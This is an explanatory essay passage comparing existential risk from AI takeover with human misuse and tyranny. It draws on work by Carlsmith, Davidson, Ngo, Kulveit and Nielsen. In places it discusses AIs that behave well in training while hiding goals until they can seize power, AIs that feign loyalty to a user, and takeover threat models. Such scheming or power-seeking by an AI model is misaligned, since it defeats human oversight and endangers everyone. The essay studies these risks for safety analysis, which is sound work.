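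Each danger's contribution to the total is its probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to the outcome one wants to avoid. The figures in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What counts as the bad outcome | Misuse | AI takeover | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% × 2% = 0.4% | 5% × 50% = 2.5% | AI takeover |
| Extinction, with misuse more common and more deadly | 30% × 10% = 3% | 2% × 50% = 1% | Misuse |
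| Extinction or a permanent bad state | 20% × (2% + 40%) = 8.4% | 5% × 100% = 5% | Misuse |

In the top row, misuse is four times as likely as an AI takeover, but a takeover is 25 times as likely to cause extinction if it happens. Even if misuse were certain, it would carry a 2 percent risk of extinction, less than the 2.5 percent risk from a takeover. This gap in deadliness is large enough for the self-interest argument to settle which danger is more likely to cause extinction.

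In the middle row, misuse is one-fifth as deadly as a takeover but 15 times as likely, so it adds three times as much extinction risk. Someone could accept all of the self-interest argument's claims about motives and reasonably hold these estimates.

The bottom row uses the top row's probabilities and adds a 40 percent chance that misuse leads to permanent tyranny. This can be added to the 2 percent chance of extinction because a tyranny needs survivors, so the same event can't end in both. The row also counts every AI takeover as existential, including those that leave people alive. Misuse is now the greater danger, although its chance of causing extinction is unchanged. With these figures, the ranking changes once the chance of permanent tyranny exceeds 23 percent. Counting every AI takeover as existential matters much less. Carlsmith puts the chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment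 would be an existential catastrophe at 95 percent, and using that number would only lower the 5 percent to 4.75.

Convenient categories can easily distort comparisons of deadliness. "AI takeover" covers only the worst results of misalignment, while "misuse" can include anything from a failed fraud to a coup, so the average misuse looks mild next to a takeover. Suppose that all the extinctions in the top row's misuse figure come from a smaller group of serious attacks, which have a 4 percent chance of happening and would cause extinction 10 percent of the time. If only those attacks counted as misuse, it would look five times as deadly, but its contribution to the total risk would still be 0.4 percent. This is a good reason to compare total risks, or to compare an AI takeover with a human takeover rather than with misuse in general.

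### Estimates that people have published

Carlsmith's report makes a serious attempt at this sort of calculation. Carlsmith estimates a 65 percent chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks. If they can, he puts the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80 percent, and the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones at 40 percent. If all of that is true, he estimates a 65 percent chance that such systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a 40 percent chance that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. He gives a 95 percent chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these estimates gives a total risk of about 5 percent.

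Carlsmith never thought the estimate was stable, and raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022. Low and high guesses for the individual steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. Carlsmith also deliberately left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so the estimate covers only misalignment. Judging whether misuse is the smaller risk also requires an estimate for misuse.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and about an 8 percent chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which may include more than misuse in the strict sense. The reviewer thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably be able to kill everyone but still sees more danger elsewhere, much as in the middle row of the table.

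The 2.6 percent comes from multiplying together each safeguard's chance of failing. The reviewer notes that even if each of five safeguards had a 90 percent chance of failing, all five would fail only 59 percent of the time. A commenter objected that errors in these estimates are correlated. Someone who is too hopeful about one safeguard is probably too hopeful about the others, so the true figure might be much higher than the product. The reviewer does say that each probability is conditional on the other safeguards having failed. That is the right way to set up the calculation, but the same optimism could still affect every step.

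Timing affects the probabilities too. *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk* argues that misused AI short of AGI will be able to do serious harm well before a misaligned AGI can. If so, people will have more years to misuse AI, although the early systems will be weaker. A participant in the online discussion *Do any of the AI risk evaluations focus on humans* instead thought the risk of an AI takeover was "so large and so soon" that it outweighed the danger from engineered viruses, which would have been much more worrying if AGI were 20 years away. The self-interest argument cannot resolve this disagreement about dates.

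### From total risk to useful work

Deciding which risk should get more work requires knowing how much the work would reduce each one, as well as which is larger. In the middle row, for example, misuse adds a 3 percent risk of extinction and AI takeover adds 1 percent. If another year of research would reduce the misuse risk by a tenth, it would remove 0.3 percentage points. If the same year spent on AI takeover would halve that risk, it would remove 0.5 points, so the year would be better spent on AI takeover even though it is the smaller risk. The result could as easily go the other way, depending on how many people already work on each problem and how much one more could achieve.

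The two risks also affect each other, because making AI more obedient can make misuse easier. With the figures in the bottom row, research that halved the chance of an AI takeover would reduce existential risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the same research raised the chance of misuse from 20 to 25 percent, it would add back 2.1 points, cancelling most of the benefit.

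## The case that a human takeover could be as bad or worse

Making AI more obedient lowers the risk of an AI takeover but raises the risk of a human one, so it matters which would be worse. According to the self-interest argument, a human takeover would be less bad because more people would probably survive it. Critics reply that the survivors could suffer terribly under a human ruler and never be able to end it, and that an AI that seized power might treat them better.

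### Good behaviour in training

Davidson begins *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* by comparing ordinary people with ordinary AI models. People fall well short of their own moral standards, while he found the models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than people usually are. He traces the difference to rewards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, so people have a strong instinct to be selfish when they can get away with it. Upbringing and culture correct some of this, but nobody can read another person's thoughts or watch everything they do, so subtle selfishness is still rewarded.

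AI developers have more control over a model than parents have over a child. Models first learn from a huge body of human writing, some of it malicious. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. They can monitor a model throughout training and reward kindness far more often than any parent could. Davidson concludes that such an AI would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, though it might still seek power, since caring about human welfare can itself be a reason to want it.

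The weak point is that developers reward a model's behaviour rather than its motives. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave as well as possible until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward. An AI that cared only about paperclips would be rewarded as much as a kind one. If the critic is right, good behaviour in training is poor evidence about the goals of systems that could seize power.

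Other participants argued about whether existing models' kindness was genuine. One called it a role that the underlying system could drop. Another replied that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. But nobody has seen how a model behaves just after taking over the world, and a third participant thought this situation might be too unlike the model's training for its past behavior to predict what it would do.

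Davidson had another worry about his own argument, which was that internet text was running out. He expected later models to learn mostly from tasks scored by software, such as programming, games and AI research. This training favours drives like making steady progress, using resources well and doing only what the task requires. An AI with only these drives could run the world very efficiently but produce almost nothing that people value. Davidson still expected some of the kindness to survive. He suggested that developers could strengthen it by training a programming model in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how it treated them.

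Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accepted Davidson's view if alignment turns out to be easy, and thought that training with small amounts of human feedback might have kept it easy. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and thought this would make AI both more likely to take over and worse once in charge. Another participant answered that training data would still shape a model's values under the new methods. The claim that AI is nicer than people therefore depends on how developers train it, and evidence from the chatbots of early 2025 may not apply to their successors.

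### Who would seize power

Davidson compares the AI that would seize power with the human who would, because the average person will not take over the world and perhaps the average AI will not either. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, people's values averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs' values averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Only agents below −1 seized power, about 16 percent of the people and 25 percent of the AIs. The AIs that seized power had worse values than the people who did, averaging −2.8 compared with −1.5.

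This result depends on people differing much less than AIs. If the human spread is also 3, the people who seize power average −3.1, slightly worse than the AIs. The ranking switches at a human spread of about 2.7. Davidson suspects that the bad end of the human range is long, because anyone who seized the world for themselves and a few friends would probably be self-obsessed and ruthless.

The route to power also affects who gets it. One commenter imagined a company that refuses, for safety reasons, to let its AI do AI research but fails to protect the model from theft. The AI would then be controlled by someone willing and able to break into a major company or a government. The commenter expected a typical takeover by such a person to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in control would be less alarming, while any AI that took over would still have schemed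 against humans.

The cut-off at −1 does not account for Davidson's point that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on their long-term aims. A takeover selects for bad goals only to the extent that people with bad goals also tend to lack that respect.

Suppose the same shares of people and AIs seize power, with the original spreads of 1 and 3, but they do so because they lack restraint. If the correlation between restraint and good values is 0.3, the AIs that seize power average −0.1 and the people average −0.5, so the AIs are now the better rulers. This holds as long as the correlation is below about 0.44. Davidson thinks the correlation could be fairly weak for AI, because developers might succeed in giving it decent goals and still fail to make it accept human control.

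All these examples assume that the average AI has better values than the average person. Many researchers reject this assumption. One critic already expected any AI capable of taking over to have more or less random goals, so this person would learn almost nothing new about an AI's goals from the fact that it had taken over. Another participant noted that alignment work matters most in worlds where it narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails, and that an AI from a narrow failure is more likely to have kept some human values. This supports Davidson's conclusion in those worlds, but not if developers are nowhere near success.

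Davidson also doubts that an AI's goals would be truly alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both learn, and that developers will try hard to steer AI toward the good ones. An AI's values might still change as it learned more, but human values have changed too; people a thousand years ago, for example, might have said that only God was good.

An AI system can understand a concept without caring about it, however, and training often produces unintended goals. A critic gave the example of a system that was meant to identify tumours but had learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers could describe that mistake in ordinary words. The critic expected mistakes to become harder to describe as systems grew more complex, but admitted to having no strong evidence for this.

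### Cruel people in power

Davidson's comparison depends heavily on the character of people who seek absolute power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann examine that character using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no concern for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most people have these traits slightly, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who have some of them to a high degree. They argue that such people often reach the top because they are obsessed with power and may be better at getting it.

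Their examples include Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler, who had the slow hanging of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler watched the film over and over. Like a vain ruler who needs an audience, a sadistic ruler has a selfish reason to keep people alive, but he wants them alive so that he can make them suffer.

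The historical evidence is only suggestive. As Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, it is hard to assess the personalities of people long dead, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extremist ideology could explain many of these atrocities. Some people who rose to power in autocracies, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, governed relatively well. A takeover that relied on technical skill and didn't require winning over a party or an army might also favour different people from those who rose to power in the twentieth century.

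Malevolent leaders would also make an AI takeover more likely. Psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking, so Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent person in charge of an AI project to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

### Whether security would soften a ruler

Dictators do much of their harm for practical reasons, such as frightening rivals or rewarding supporters. Davidson suggests that someone who already ruled the world and had advanced technology and material abundance would have less reason to mistreat people and might behave better. A ruler whose machines could house, feed and cure everyone would also sacrifice almost nothing by ordering them to do it, so even slightly more goodwill than ill will would be enough.

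But rulers have practical reasons to spare people as well as to harm them. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation. The commenter thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI or a person he preferred. Absolute security would remove both kinds of practical reason and leave only what the ruler wanted for its own sake. A frightened or greedy ruler might well treat people better under those conditions, but one who enjoyed revenge would have no reason to.

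Davidson counts competence in favour of AI rulers, because a human is more likely to make an enormous mistake, for instance in handling threats from other powers. He grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. Advice from a superintelligent AI might help, but only if the ruler wanted to hear it.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is an essay about people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. In its example, the leader of a theocracy who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He might not want the truth, because to correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him that pain and change the world to match his beliefs instead.

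Some alignment researchers have proposed that an AI should follow the wishes its user would have after learning more and becoming more like the person they want to be. The essay argues that this approach could fail with a fanatic too, because the person he wants to be is more devout and less open to doubt. No experiment has shown how such a person would change over centuries of safety and good advice, so both optimistic and pessimistic predictions rest on guesses about human nature.

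### Survivors who can never recover

The standard reply is that humanity can recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction. This reply is strong if the dictatorship will eventually fall. But AI could remove the causes that usually led the most totalitarian regimes of the past to end or become milder.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest did not overthrow the worst fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear. Radical life extension, or a working copy of the ruler's brain on a computer, could extend their rule beyond a normal human lifespan. AI could also monitor the population and replace police and soldiers, making revolt harder to organise and mutiny impossible.

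How much this weakens the hope of recovery depends on how likely the regime still is to collapse. A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 percent, the chance of lasting a thousand years rises to about 90 percent, but the chance of lasting 100,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually ends the regime, so permanent lock-in requires the risk to keep shrinking. That might happen if an immortal ruler's AI kept getting better at preventing revolt.

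Someone who cares mainly about the very distant future could therefore accept even 10,000 years of tyranny to avoid extinction, provided that a free society followed. That condition may not hold, because another dictator could inherit the same AI systems. People who also care about the roughly 400 generations who would live and die in the meantime might not accept the trade.

Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and a means of becoming immortal. They class permanent rule by such a person as both an existential risk and a suffering risk, because it would rule out any better future and leave nobody to restrain the ruler's sadism. The reply about recovery is almost irrelevant to such a regime, since it would apply only if the lock-in were less complete than the ruler intended.

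### Outcomes worse than extinction

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips may kill people, but it has little reason to torture them, because very few goals are easier to achieve by causing as much pain as possible. Humans sometimes want others to suffer for its own sake, out of sadism or revenge or because they think the victims deserve it. Some researchers therefore expect the worst futures to come from people who control obedient AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (suffering risks) states that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent them.

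This difference is lost in the bell curves, where an AI's values can be as bad as any sadist's. Suppose instead that an empty world scores −2 and that an AI with no interest in suffering can do no worse. With the original averages, the AIs that seize power then average −1.8 instead of −2.8, and the human spread needs to be only about 1.4, instead of 2.7, for the human rulers to be worse. This floor is too simple, however, because AIs might threaten one another with atrocities during a conflict, or acquire a taste for threats and punishment from the people who made them, a possibility that Althaus and Baumann also raise.

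A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some idea of how many people might approve of unlimited punishment. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell did not exist, humanity should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the worst people, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. The share who met all three conditions was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

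These answers are weak evidence of what participants would actually do. The questions were abstract, the online samples did not represent whole populations, and many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next. Agreeing with a statement is also easy, and most of those who agreed would presumably recoil from carrying it out. But a human takeover would put one person or a small group in charge, so it could be dangerous even if few people would act on such views. People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism, with a modest correlation of 0.25.

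The same essay attributes about 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, some 174 million people, to fanatical movements and regimes. It acknowledges that this classification involves many judgement calls. If the classification is roughly right, the self-interest argument has a further problem. Many fanatics willingly die for their cause, so their self-interest is a poor guide to what they would do with an obedient AI.

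How much this matters depends on one's ethics. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay thought that almost no outcome is as bad as extinction, but made an exception for the eternal torture that suffering-risk researchers worry about. Someone who agrees can still prefer a human takeover if such torture is unlikely enough. For people who put preventing extreme suffering above everything else, even a small chance of it could outweigh the benefit of having survivors.

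### How far a dictator's wishes reach

One sceptic doubted that a dictator would leave distant galaxies alone, because people often have strong and ugly views about how everyone else should live. The sceptic added that a purely selfish ruler would have no reason to let people settle distant places, and could send self-replicating probes to collect all the matter and energy within reach, to stay alive for as long as physics allows.

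*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a partial answer by separating selfish rulers from zealous ones. Most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two and would find the rest meaningless. A moral or religious cause has no such limit, since more matter can always be used to serve it. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a ruler who wants comfort and admiration would leave distant places alone, provided that fear of death does not make them hoard resources. That hope is much weaker if the ruler wants the whole universe to obey one doctrine.

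Zealots could do enormous harm without ruling everything, because even 1 percent of a settled universe could contain far more victims than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. The essay describes a future in which several powers last indefinitely and zealots permanently hold 1 percent of the reachable universe. If defence is much easier than attack, the other powers might be unable to stop them, just as North Korea's nuclear weapons already deter far stronger countries.

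### Whether other people's values are alien too

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether even a kind and thoughtful ruler would create a good future, if the reasons people give for fearing AI are correct. One of those reasons is the fragility of value, Yudkowsky's term for the idea that a future built by a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. If the agent's idea of a good life left out boredom, for instance, it might repeat a single pleasant experience forever.

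Two similar goals usually lead to the same actions when the choices are few and familiar. But a superintelligence searches among vastly more possibilities, and the option that scores highest on one goal may be no better than a random choice when judged by the other. This reasoning applies to human goals as well as to those of machines.

Human moral views do seem to diverge when taken to extremes. Most agree that people should give to charity and should not steal from the poor. But someone who took one view to an extreme might fill the universe with bliss, while someone who cared only about preventing suffering might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, so by Yudkowsky's standards they might destroy nearly everything of value. Selfish people's goals conflict even more directly, since Bob wants good things for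 Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and then to distrust even their own later self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith disagrees with that conclusion and thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximising AI, both at sparing people's lives and at making the future good to live in. But he argues that the usual case against AI needs a further claim to explain why small differences between humans are tolerable.

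The obvious reason to expect better from a human ruler is that humans share bodies, brains and upbringings, and so would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it is false and value is fragile, most human rulers would waste the future almost as completely as a misaligned AI would. If value is less fragile, a human ruler looks better, but so does an AI whose values are only roughly human. Either way, the gap narrows between a human ruler and an AI that has learned something of what people care about. If value is less fragile, an AI that wanted only paperclips would still be far worse than most people.

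Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with total control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one can impose a plan on everyone else. A commenter added that population growth fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own, and few would call that a disaster. Limits on power would protect people from both a human dictator and a misaligned AI, but they would not be enough by themselves. If there were many powerful AIs and none of them cared about humans, people would have little to bargain with.

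## The case that motives are the wrong thing to compare

People who fear a misaligned AI more and people who fear a human tyrant more both assume that a single agent would cause the catastrophe and that its wishes would decide how bad it is. Some researchers doubt this because they expect people and AIs to cause disasters together, or expect disasters that nobody wanted. Others think the power that AI makes available matters more than anyone's wishes.

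### People and AIs in the same plot

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because AI is changing from a tool into an agent. Someone who misuses an agent gives it a goal, and from then on the agent behaves much as it would if it had adopted the goal by itself.

Ngo thinks the technical defences overlap too. Companies can use much of the same equipment to monitor models for rogue behaviour and users for criminal requests. Detecting a model that hides its aims and then abruptly changes its behaviour is nearly the same problem as detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted. Secret messages between AIs resemble jailbreaks, the inputs people write to get past a model's safeguards.

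Ngo says that for governments, it matters more who is involved. If terrorists might use openly released AI to build bioweapons, that is a reason to restrict its release. But the worst bioweapons would probably be made by states, which will have the AI anyway, and in that case open release might help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He argues that those trying to stop such a group usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

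Suppose a general asks an AI to plan a coup, and training has given the AI an unintended goal, such as acquiring as much computing power as possible. If the government falls, the general takes power and the AI gets the country's data centres. Until then, the AI behaves as it would if it were loyal to the general, and the security services would try to stop the plot in the same way whatever the AI's goal was.

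The self-interest argument applies only if the general can still correct the AI or switch it off. In that case, his wish for living subjects will protect at least some people. If he can't, people's survival depends instead on the AI's goals and what it still needs from them. The general may not know whether he still has control, since an AI with this goal has reason to obey him for as long as he is useful.

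The risks from misuse and misalignment are hard to add up separately because one disaster can involve both. Suppose a general stages a coup using an AI that has an unintended goal. If the coup has a 30 percent chance of ending with the AI in control, and half of those outcomes kill everyone, it carries a 15 percent risk of extinction. The general never wanted that, and most people would blame it on misalignment, but stopping him would have removed the whole risk. An AI without the unintended goal would also have removed it, though the general would then become dictator. Listing the 15 percent only under misalignment therefore undervalues protection against coups, while listing it under both headings counts the same deaths twice.

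Ngo's proposal suits people trying to prevent a seizure of power. The self-interest argument is mainly about what happens if they fail, and at that point it matters a great deal whether the general or the AI would win a dispute between them.

Grace gives an example in which nobody plots anything. Bob's firm will thrive if he buys an AI that devises business strategies and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if purchases like his continue, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. The AIs turn out to want only that certain businesses nominally succeed, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on a host of thriving twenty-first-century companies. The strange values that win are the AIs', but Bob knowingly preferred this to a long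 human future in which his business did less well. The legislators who left the choice to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

Bob has good reason to want his customers alive for the next thirty years, but no selfish reason to prevent harm that will arrive centuries after he dies.

A defender of the self-interest argument can reply that Bob and the AI are not equally to blame. If Bob refuses to buy the system, a competitor will buy it and little will change. If the AIs had the goals their makers intended, Bob's firm could thrive without humanity losing its future. This is a good reply to Grace's example, but it depends on the AIs having goals of their own.

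### Selfish people and disasters nobody wanted

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to a similar division in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. "Accident" here means any disaster the developers did not intend, including one caused by misaligned AI. Krueger thinks calling a disaster an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that someone malicious got the result they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He therefore thinks most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change, and expects reckless deployment unless regulation prevents it.

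Selfishness is a safeguard in the self-interest argument but a cause of the danger in Krueger's. It can be both because a selfish person counts only their own share of a loss. A selfish executive who accepts a 1 percent chance that a project will kill everyone considers only the risk to their own life, but in a world of eight billion people the expected death toll is 80 million.

Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". Engineers speak of aircraft accidents and still blame the manufacturer, and the official report on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Others defended the underlying distinction. One wrote that there is a natural difference between an AGI that does terrible things its developers intended and one that does terrible things they did not intend. Another had found that newcomers keep assuming talk of extinction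 must be about villains, even after repeated correction, so they need the distinction to understand misalignment at all.

Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. One of the defenders described a case that supports him, in which two sides fight a war with obedient AGIs and humanity dies in the crossfire. This is extinction by misuse in the wide sense of the word, even though everyone responsible wanted to live and neither side need be especially wicked.

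### Losing control without a takeover

Combatants in a war want to win something, but *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without a war, a coup or a power grab by AI. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending, so the economy is largely people making things for other people. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and police.

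AI could remove this dependence through a long series of sensible decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than a firm whose managers check everything, so the more careful firm loses business. A state that keeps humans in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind a rival that does not. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI harder to do without. As wages shrink, people lose influence as customers. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue.

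In the milder version of this future, people remain prosperous, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but less and less of the economy responds to what they want. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think either version could amount to an existential catastrophe, even though the milder one would leave billions of people alive.

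Some remedies would shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a small-scale version, in which an AI assistant that helps its user in a shared space can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens there, even without any malicious aim.

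The reply that worked against Grace's example fails here because correcting the AIs' goals would not be enough. A company's owners will probably want humanity to survive, as the self-interest argument predicts. But each can still gain by replacing people, and an owner who refuses may lose the company to someone willing to do it.

One objection is that people would notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. Obedient AIs could help them by forecasting the danger and working out agreements to limit it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this in time, because companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that make further automation easier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment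 might instead bring strikes, riots or a change of government that slows the technology down. That seems most likely early on, while companies and armies still need people.

Competition between AIs might also fail to keep human help valuable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which several AIs compete to work with humans and only one can win. Let θ be the fraction of the winner's output that a rival achieves without human help. Competition can then raise the human share of the output to 1 − θ, the full value of what people contribute. That share is 40 percent when θ is 0.6 and 1 percent when θ is 0.99, and it falls to nothing as the AIs stop needing people, however many of them compete. *alignment is not all you need* raises the same worry, that once AI generates all the wealth, people have no leverage to make sure they are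 treated well. They would then have to rely on laws that others chose to keep enforcing, or on somebody's goodwill.

A defender of the self-interest argument can treat gradual disempowerment as a separate danger that doesn't change the ranking of misuse and misalignment. That is consistent, but the ranking then doesn't show how gradual disempowerment compares with the other two.

### Power in anyone's hands

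Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that a superintelligence would confer, whether people or out-of-control machines wield it. He starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some cheap and simple technology, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one yet, but his candidates include a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Ordinary science might take centuries to find a recipe for ruin, or never find one, but a superintelligence could do it quickly.

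Nielsen thinks that making individual AIs refuse dangerous requests would not solve this problem. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm, and armies are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds the harmful part. Safeguards are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

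Nielsen emphatically rejects the view, which readers sometimes attribute to him, that misuse is the real danger and rogue AI is not. He thinks the debate shouldn't center on whether an AI escapes control, partly because people who find an escape implausible then dismiss existential risk altogether. He answers the objection that most people don't want to blow up the world by saying that a great many do want to dominate others, and that their rivalry would push the available power to dangerous levels.

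Access can matter more than motive. Suppose each person who has a recipe for ruin independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. If ten people have it, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent. If 10,000 people have it, the risk is about 63 percent, even though nobody is any more malicious.

But motives still matter in this arithmetic. If each of the 10,000 had only a 1 in 10 million chance of using the recipe, the yearly risk would be back to about 0.1 percent. Proponents of the self-interest argument think that chance is tiny for nearly all humans and could be close to 1 for a misaligned AI that gains by removing people. Nielsen's argument gives them reason to worry about how many people hold the power, but not to change either estimate.

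Nielsen also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without causing extinction. A recipe that killed 90 percent of humanity would leave about 800 million survivors. Nielsen warns that war and broken infrastructure would kill many of them too, but that still falls short of killing everyone. His case is therefore stronger for catastrophe in general than for extinction, which is what the self-interest argument is mainly about.

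### Whether misuse comes first

Misuse may become catastrophic at a lower level of AI capability than a takeover would require. A terrorist already has the goal, the money and the ability to do physical work, and may need an AI only for the missing expertise. An AI acting alone would have to supply all four.

New abilities also spread quickly. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but after another developer released a similar model, Stable Diffusion, people soon used it to make both. The same could happen with models that can help design weapons.

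An early disaster could make a later one less likely by preventing anyone from building more advanced AI. Suppose the chance of a misaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe is 15 percent if humanity builds AGI. If there is a 20 percent chance that misuse destroys civilization or permanently halts AI research before then, the overall risk from misaligned AGI is 12 percent. The chance of such a misuse disaster would have to be more than two in three to bring that risk below 5 percent.

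That condition is hard to meet. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be horrifying, but AI companies could keep operating afterwards. The attack might frighten governments into controlling AI more tightly, or into racing one another to build it. Coming first makes misuse more urgent to prepare for, but no more likely to end humanity.

The head start may also be shortest for the most dangerous attacks. Suppose someone instructs every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The first model able to do this would probably appear at about the same time as the first model that could do something similar without being asked. For lesser attacks, such as causing a blackout or an epidemic, the head start could be much longer.

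### If AI never becomes hostile

The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that AI will not form hostile goals and that people are therefore the main danger. He is still comparing motives, but he reverses the usual ranking because some people do want to harm others. An essay in Noema likewise warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, manipulation and military misuse. It accepts that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance if it behaved unexpectedly in an autonomous nuclear launch system, though that would be an accident rather than misuse.

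If Huemer is right, the self-interest argument fails, because it depends on the claim that a misaligned AI would get rid of people. Misuse could still be a small danger, since people could be the main threat in a world that was fairly safe.

The usual reply is that an AI can be deadly without being hostile. Bostrom's imaginary AI that calculates pi has no grudge against anyone but still has reason to take the resources people need to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. For Huemer's conclusion to hold, AI would therefore have to lack hostility and also avoid acquiring impersonal goals that conflict with human survival.

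Few people can be certain of that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's judgement that it is hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking is a large existential risk or that it is none. Even a small doubt can matter. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI will never have such goals, but would put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 20 percent if it did, faces an overall risk of 2 percent. By those estimates, misuse is the more likely cause of extinction only if its risk is higher than 2 percent.

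## Would a misaligned AI have any reason to keep people alive?

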